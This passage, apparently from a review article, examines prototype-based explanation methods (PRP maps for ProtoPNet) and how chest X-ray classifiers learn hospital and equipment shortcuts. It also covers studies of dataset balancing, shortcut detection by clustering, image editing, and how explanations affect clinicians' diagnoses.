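PRP did better than the enlarged heatmaps in all five settings and better than SmoothGrads in four. For ProtoTree, the enlarged heatmaps were barely better than random ones. The results varied a lot from image to image, so PRP's better average doesn't guarantee a better map for any particular image.

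Xu-Darme and colleagues also found that coarse, enlarged heatmaps can suggest a bias that isn't there. They counted a prototype as focused on the background, such as branches or sky, if less than 5% of its highlighted area overlapped the bird. By that measure, 35.4% of ProtoTree's bird prototypes focused on the background according to the enlarged heatmaps, but only 0.5%, a single prototype, did according to PRP. For ProtoPNet with ResNet50, the figures were only 2.0% and 1.3%, probably because the researchers had cropped those photographs to the bird.

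Researchers have since used PRP to study other prototype models. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* uses it partly because of Xu-Darme and colleagues' results. *ProtoMask* (2025) also used it, but found that the PRP map for a ProtoPNet was still spread across the image, with no clear focus on one feature.

### What a good-looking map can miss

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, had already objected to the rule that PRP uses for most layers. When a method counts only positive contributions, each step back through the network multiplies the relevance by a table of non-negative numbers. After many such steps, the relevance tends to form the same pattern whatever values it started from, and only the pattern's strength varies. The map then depends mostly on the early layers, which detect simple features, and hardly at all on the later layers, which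 determine the answer.

In one of their examples, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical. Using a different rule for the final layers, much as PRP does, did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, a deeper network from the same family as the one in the X-ray study.

Sixt and colleagues wrote before PRP existed, and their result may not fully apply to it. PRP starts from a single grid cell, so maps for different prototypes can at least highlight different places. They did in the horse model, which had separate prototypes for the horse's mouth, its legs, the rider and the watermark. Xu-Darme and colleagues' results also show that PRP finds pixels that affect the score. However, a map could pass both tests by highlighting whatever is prominent near the best-matching cell, even if only some of it resembles the prototype. Printed text is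 very prominent in the corner of an X-ray. Scrambling the prototypes or the later layers, then checking whether the maps changed, would help to show whether PRP does this.

Even a map that highlights exactly the right pixels shows only where the evidence is, not what that evidence is. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) trained ProtoPNets on 200 bird species after heavily compressing the images of 100 of them as JPEG files. They pointed out that such uneven compression could happen by accident when training data comes from several sources. On compressed test images, the prototypes matched sensible parts of the bird. But on the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to a person, the similarity scores fell sharply. The models had partly learned to recognise compression, which the explanations did not reveal.

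Hoffmann and colleagues were especially worried about medical images, where people are less likely to notice such a mistake. The X-ray study has this weakness because networks can tell these hospitals apart without any text. A prototype that matched the texture of one hospital's images could produce a map centred on the lungs, just like a prototype that matched pneumonia. The maps therefore support the claim that the unbalanced models used printed text, but not the stronger claim that the most extreme ones used only that text. This is less of a concern for the balanced model, because the hospital did not predict the label in its training data.

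Hoffmann and colleagues made ProtoPNets more robust by training them on deliberately altered images, though this reduced accuracy somewhat. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta (2023) suggested that networks and people differ in which images they treat as similar mainly because earlier prototype models encouraged interpretability only at the level of whole classes.

ProtoPNet also has a problem that better maps would not fix. It explains a decision by displaying the prototypes with the highest scores, but weaker matches also count towards the total. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) shows that the top matches alone may not be enough to justify the decision, and proposes explanations that are formally guaranteed to be sufficient. According to the survey *This looks like what?* (2025), researchers do not yet consider prototype models a valuable alternative to post-hoc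 explanation.

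## What the authors advise, and how the advice has held up

Gautam and colleagues recommend that anyone who trains a model on images from several hospitals balance the labels across sources, so that the disease is equally common in each hospital's images. They also recommend using self-explaining models, so that people can see when a model has learned a shortcut. They recommend this even when the sources are balanced, because their own model trained on balanced data still responded to a chest tube.

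The paper's advice implies two checks, though it doesn't set out a procedure for auditing a model. Before training, a developer can count how often each label occurs in each hospital's images. After training, they can look at what the prototypes respond to. An auditor who knows where each image came from can also build test sets that reverse the link between hospital and disease, a check that the experiment suggests but the authors don't propose.

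### What happens when real datasets are combined

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested balancing on a much larger scale than that experiment did. They used four image collections: ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, PadChest and MIMIC-CXR. For each of nine labels, such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart or "No Finding", they trained networks on one hospital's images and then on the same images plus a second hospital's. With 12 ways to choose a starting hospital and an added one, the nine labels gave 108 comparisons. They trained each model three times.

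They scored the models by worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any of four groups of test images (diseased and non-diseased images from each hospital). A model that relied only on which hospital an image came from would score zero, however high its overall accuracy, because it would miss every case of pneumonia at one of the two hospitals.

Adding the second hospital's images to the training data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 cases, even though it made the training data more like the test data, which always came from both hospitals. When the researchers kept the training set the same size by replacing some of the first hospital's images with the second's, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of cases.

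In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose on images where the hospital was a correct clue to the diagnosis and fell on images where it was a wrong one. This pattern suggests that shortcuts caused the errors. A model that starts to use the hospital as a clue should produce it, whereas better detection of the disease shouldn't lower accuracy on any group of images.

Results for pneumonia were especially poor, with few improvements and many large drops. Median worst-group accuracy was 16% for pneumonia and 36% for an enlarged heart. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network relies more on the hospital when the disease is harder to see. This fits the difference Gautam and colleagues found between pneumonia and the easier "abnormal" label.

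Compton and colleagues then balanced each pair of hospitals by discarding non-diseased images from the one with the lower disease rate until the two rates matched. Balancing improved the result in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a second hospital had made it worse, but training on the balanced pair beat training on one hospital alone in only 33 of those 45. Adding a second hospital had helped in the other 61 cases, and balancing made the result worse in 26 of them.

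### Why balancing can fail

Part of the problem is that balancing discards data. In Compton and colleagues' version of the data, 6.82% of the MIMIC-CXR images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.31% of the NIH images. To raise the NIH rate to 6.82%, a developer would have to discard roughly 91,000 of the 113,000 NIH images. Gautam and colleagues' experiment could not show the effect of discarding data, because all eleven of their training sets were the same size.

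After balancing, 27% of the two-hospital models still did worse than a model trained on one hospital. The share fell to 16% when Compton and colleagues held the amount of data constant, so the data lost in balancing explains only some of the failures.

For the rest, they point to a theoretical result. Balancing makes the hospital useless on its own as a clue to disease, but the same image feature can still mean different things at different hospitals. Suppose a faint haze usually indicates disease at hospital A, while at hospital B the scanner often produces the same haze in healthy patients. Even if the two hospitals have identical disease rates, a hazy image from A is more likely to show disease than one from B. A network can adjust for this if it identifies the hospital perfectly, but otherwise it has to give the haze a weight somewhere between what suits A and what suits B, and that weight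 may be wrong when the mix of patients changes.

Oddly, this means balancing should work best when the hospital is easiest to recognise. Some evidence supports this. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the hospital could be identified from the atelectasis models' internal features about 93% of the time, compared with 99% for other models. But this is only one disease, and the difference is fairly small.

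Usually, though, a network can recognise the hospital even from a tiny part of the image. Compton and colleagues trained a network on a square of just 8 by 8 pixels from the centre of each image. It identified which pair of datasets the square came from (MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, or ChestX-ray14 and PadChest) 99.6% of the time. It identified the exact dataset 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

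### Shortcuts inside a single hospital

Balancing the sources removes only the link between the hospital and the diagnosis. Suppose two hospitals are balanced, so that half the images from each show pneumonia, but the rate at both is 60% on the wards and 40% in the emergency department. If each department supplies half the images, a model can be right 60% of the time by diagnosing pneumonia in every image from a ward scanner and in no others. Zech and colleagues found a difference of this kind between departments at Mount Sinai.

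Chest tubes pose the same problem. A developer could balance the data by department, scanner and equipment as well as by hospital. But this only works for properties that somebody has recorded, and each extra one means discarding more images.

### Removing the marked images

The explanations might help to find a shortcut that nobody has recorded. Gautam and colleagues proposed this in 2021, after their attempt to delete the affected prototypes from a traffic-sign model failed. They suggested removing the images that contained the shortcut and retraining the model on the rest.

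To find those images, the researchers made ten PRP maps of every training image, one for each prototype of its class. They shrank the maps to 80 by 80 pixels and gave them to clustering programs, which sort items into groups without being told what the groups mean. These programs treated the ten maps as ten views of the same image and divided the images into two groups. Ideally, one group would contain the images with a yellow square and the other the clean ones.

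The table gives the share of images that three methods sorted correctly. SiMVC and Co-Reg use all ten maps. SpRAy, an earlier method from Lapuschkin and colleagues, uses one ordinary relevance map per image.

| Training data | SiMVC | Co-Reg | SpRAy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on half the stop signs | 99.43% | 99.57% | 64.66% |
| Yellow square on a fifth of the stop signs | 97.99% | 94.54% | 72.91% |
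| Yellow square on 15% of the stop signs, relabelled as speed limits | 79.44% | 99.42% | 97.61% |

A fifth of the signs were marked, so a program that labeled every image clean would score 80%. SpRAy's 72.91% is therefore a failure. SiMVC did well on the first two datasets but poorly on the third, where SpRAy did much better. A developer looking for an unknown shortcut wouldn't know in advance which method to trust.

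The marks were also artificial. Every yellow square looked much the same, and the researchers knew there was exactly one kind of mark to find, whereas X-rays contain many kinds of text and equipment. Someone would still have to look at the groups and decide which one was flawed.

Hospital shortcuts are also difficult to remove this way because every image comes from some hospital. Clustering might well separate the Stanford pneumonia images from the NIH ones, but neither group would be free of the shortcut. Removing either group would leave pneumonia images from only one hospital, the worst possible imbalance. The method suits marks that appear on only some images of a class, when those images can be removed, as with the watermark on the horse photographs.

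### Editing the image or dividing it up

Researchers can also change an X-ray and see how the model responds, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped laterality markers. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents an image generator that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray while largely preserving the patient's anatomy. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For the six conditions kept for the main tests, the requested disease was present in 89% to 99% of images.

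They used the generator to test four existing models. Adding fluid in the lungs to a normal X-ray, for example, should raise a model's score for fluid but not its score for a hernia. In all four models, adding one disease raised the scores for others, which suggests the models were partly detecting whether a patient looked ill in general. The researchers then trained a new model on both real and edited images. Its AUC was 3% to 19% higher than that of a comparable model on images from the NIH and MIMIC-CXR collections, and 1% to 11% higher in external tests for five of six diseases.

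An unintended enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of the edited images for most other conditions, so some responses counted as wrong may have been right. The new model also tended to miss a disease when another was present, because each edited image had only one disease added. Cooke and colleagues tested whether models use one disease as a shortcut for another. They did not test whether models use the hospital as a shortcut, but a generator that could make a Stanford image look like an NIH one would make that test possible.

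Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalPatchNet*, also used a self-explaining model, but one without prototypes. It cuts an X-ray into 64 squares, scores each one separately and averages the scores. No information passes between squares before the averaging, so a map of the 64 scores shows exactly how much each square contributed. This avoids the uncertainty about whether a PRP map traces the calculation correctly.

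The design was nearly as accurate as an ordinary network of the same type. Its average AUC was 0.907 against the ordinary network's 0.908 across ten of CheXpert's labels, and 0.902 against 0.911 across all fourteen. Wienholt and colleagues report that the two performed similarly except on pneumonia, the disease at issue here. They also warn that the model can't combine signs from distant parts of the chest.

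The strongest point on its maps fell inside radiologists' outlines 48.5% of the time, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM, a common post-hoc heatmap. Wienholt and colleagues caution against reading too much into this measure. They imagine a fracture detector that relies entirely on the "L" or "R" marker in the corner of an X-ray. An accurate map would always highlight the marker and so score zero, lower than a map that highlighted bones at random and sometimes hit a fracture.

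Their maps did expose a real shortcut. When the model wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung in one X-ray, the map followed a chest tube. Three post-hoc maps of the ordinary network also followed the tube, though less clearly, so in this case a developer could have found the problem without a self-explaining model. Like a PRP map, a map of the squares shows where the evidence is but doesn't identify it.

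### What clinicians do with an explanation

Kampffmeyer sees uses for transparency beyond finding flaws during development. In a 2024 webinar, summarised in the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Artificial intelligence that explains how it thinks*, he argued that healthcare professionals can double-check a model if it marks where it detects pneumonia or a broken bone. The talk also covered how to detect data that don't represent the problem a model is meant to solve, and the summary lists greater trust among the benefits of transparency. The group's later prototype models, ProtoVAE and KMEx, also pursue transparency, and KMEx can make an already trained network self-explaining without retraining it.

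Finding unrepresentative data is mainly a job for developers, who can study hundreds of maps, compare hospitals, alter the images and retrain the model. A clinician deciding whether to believe a diagnosis has only one patient and one map. Evidence that explanations help developers find unrepresentative data therefore doesn't show that they help clinicians check a diagnosis.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept that a doctor who sees a kidney highlighted can't know whether the model recognised it as a kidney. They still think explanations are useful, because clinicians who report strange highlighting can help developers notice a flaw, and developers can use explanations to reject an implausible model before paying for a clinical trial.

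Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, measured how an AI system's explanations affect individual diagnoses. They asked 85 doctors and medical students to read 80 chest X-rays each, with suggestions from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Each suggestion came with a heatmap, a written explanation, both or neither. Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained.

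Overall, the explanations made no significant difference to participants' accuracy. Their effect depended on whether their quality matched the quality of the advice. When a good heatmap accompanied a wrong suggestion, or a poor heatmap accompanied a right one, participants' accuracy was 4.9 percentage points lower than with no explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, participants who had only a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those who had only a heatmap. Yet participants liked the written explanations best and thought the system that provided them was more accurate, although all the systems were designed to be equally accurate.

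These results suggest that a doctor using a hospital detector would have good reason to distrust it if its map highlighted printed text, but would have no such warning if it relied on texture and its map covered the lungs. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, distinguishes plausible explanations, which match what a doctor expects, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model did. A doctor can judge only whether an explanation is plausible. The review still favours models that are interpretable by design when they perform as well as black boxes.

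Other studies are more encouraging. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on patients with and without the disease) of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With the explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that even explanations that can't reliably reveal a shortcut may help clinicians tell right answers from wrong ones.

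Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed that AI should explain its diagnoses. But half of the participants trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations.

The broadest evidence comes from *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was unclear. Explanations based on examples or medical concepts did better, and in several studies they were also associated with improvements in objective measures. This mildly favours prototypes, which are a kind of example, although Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence "methodologically fragile". No clinicians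 took part in Gautam and colleagues' X-ray study, so it is unknown whether a doctor shown their prototypes would notice that a model was detecting the hospital rather than the disease.
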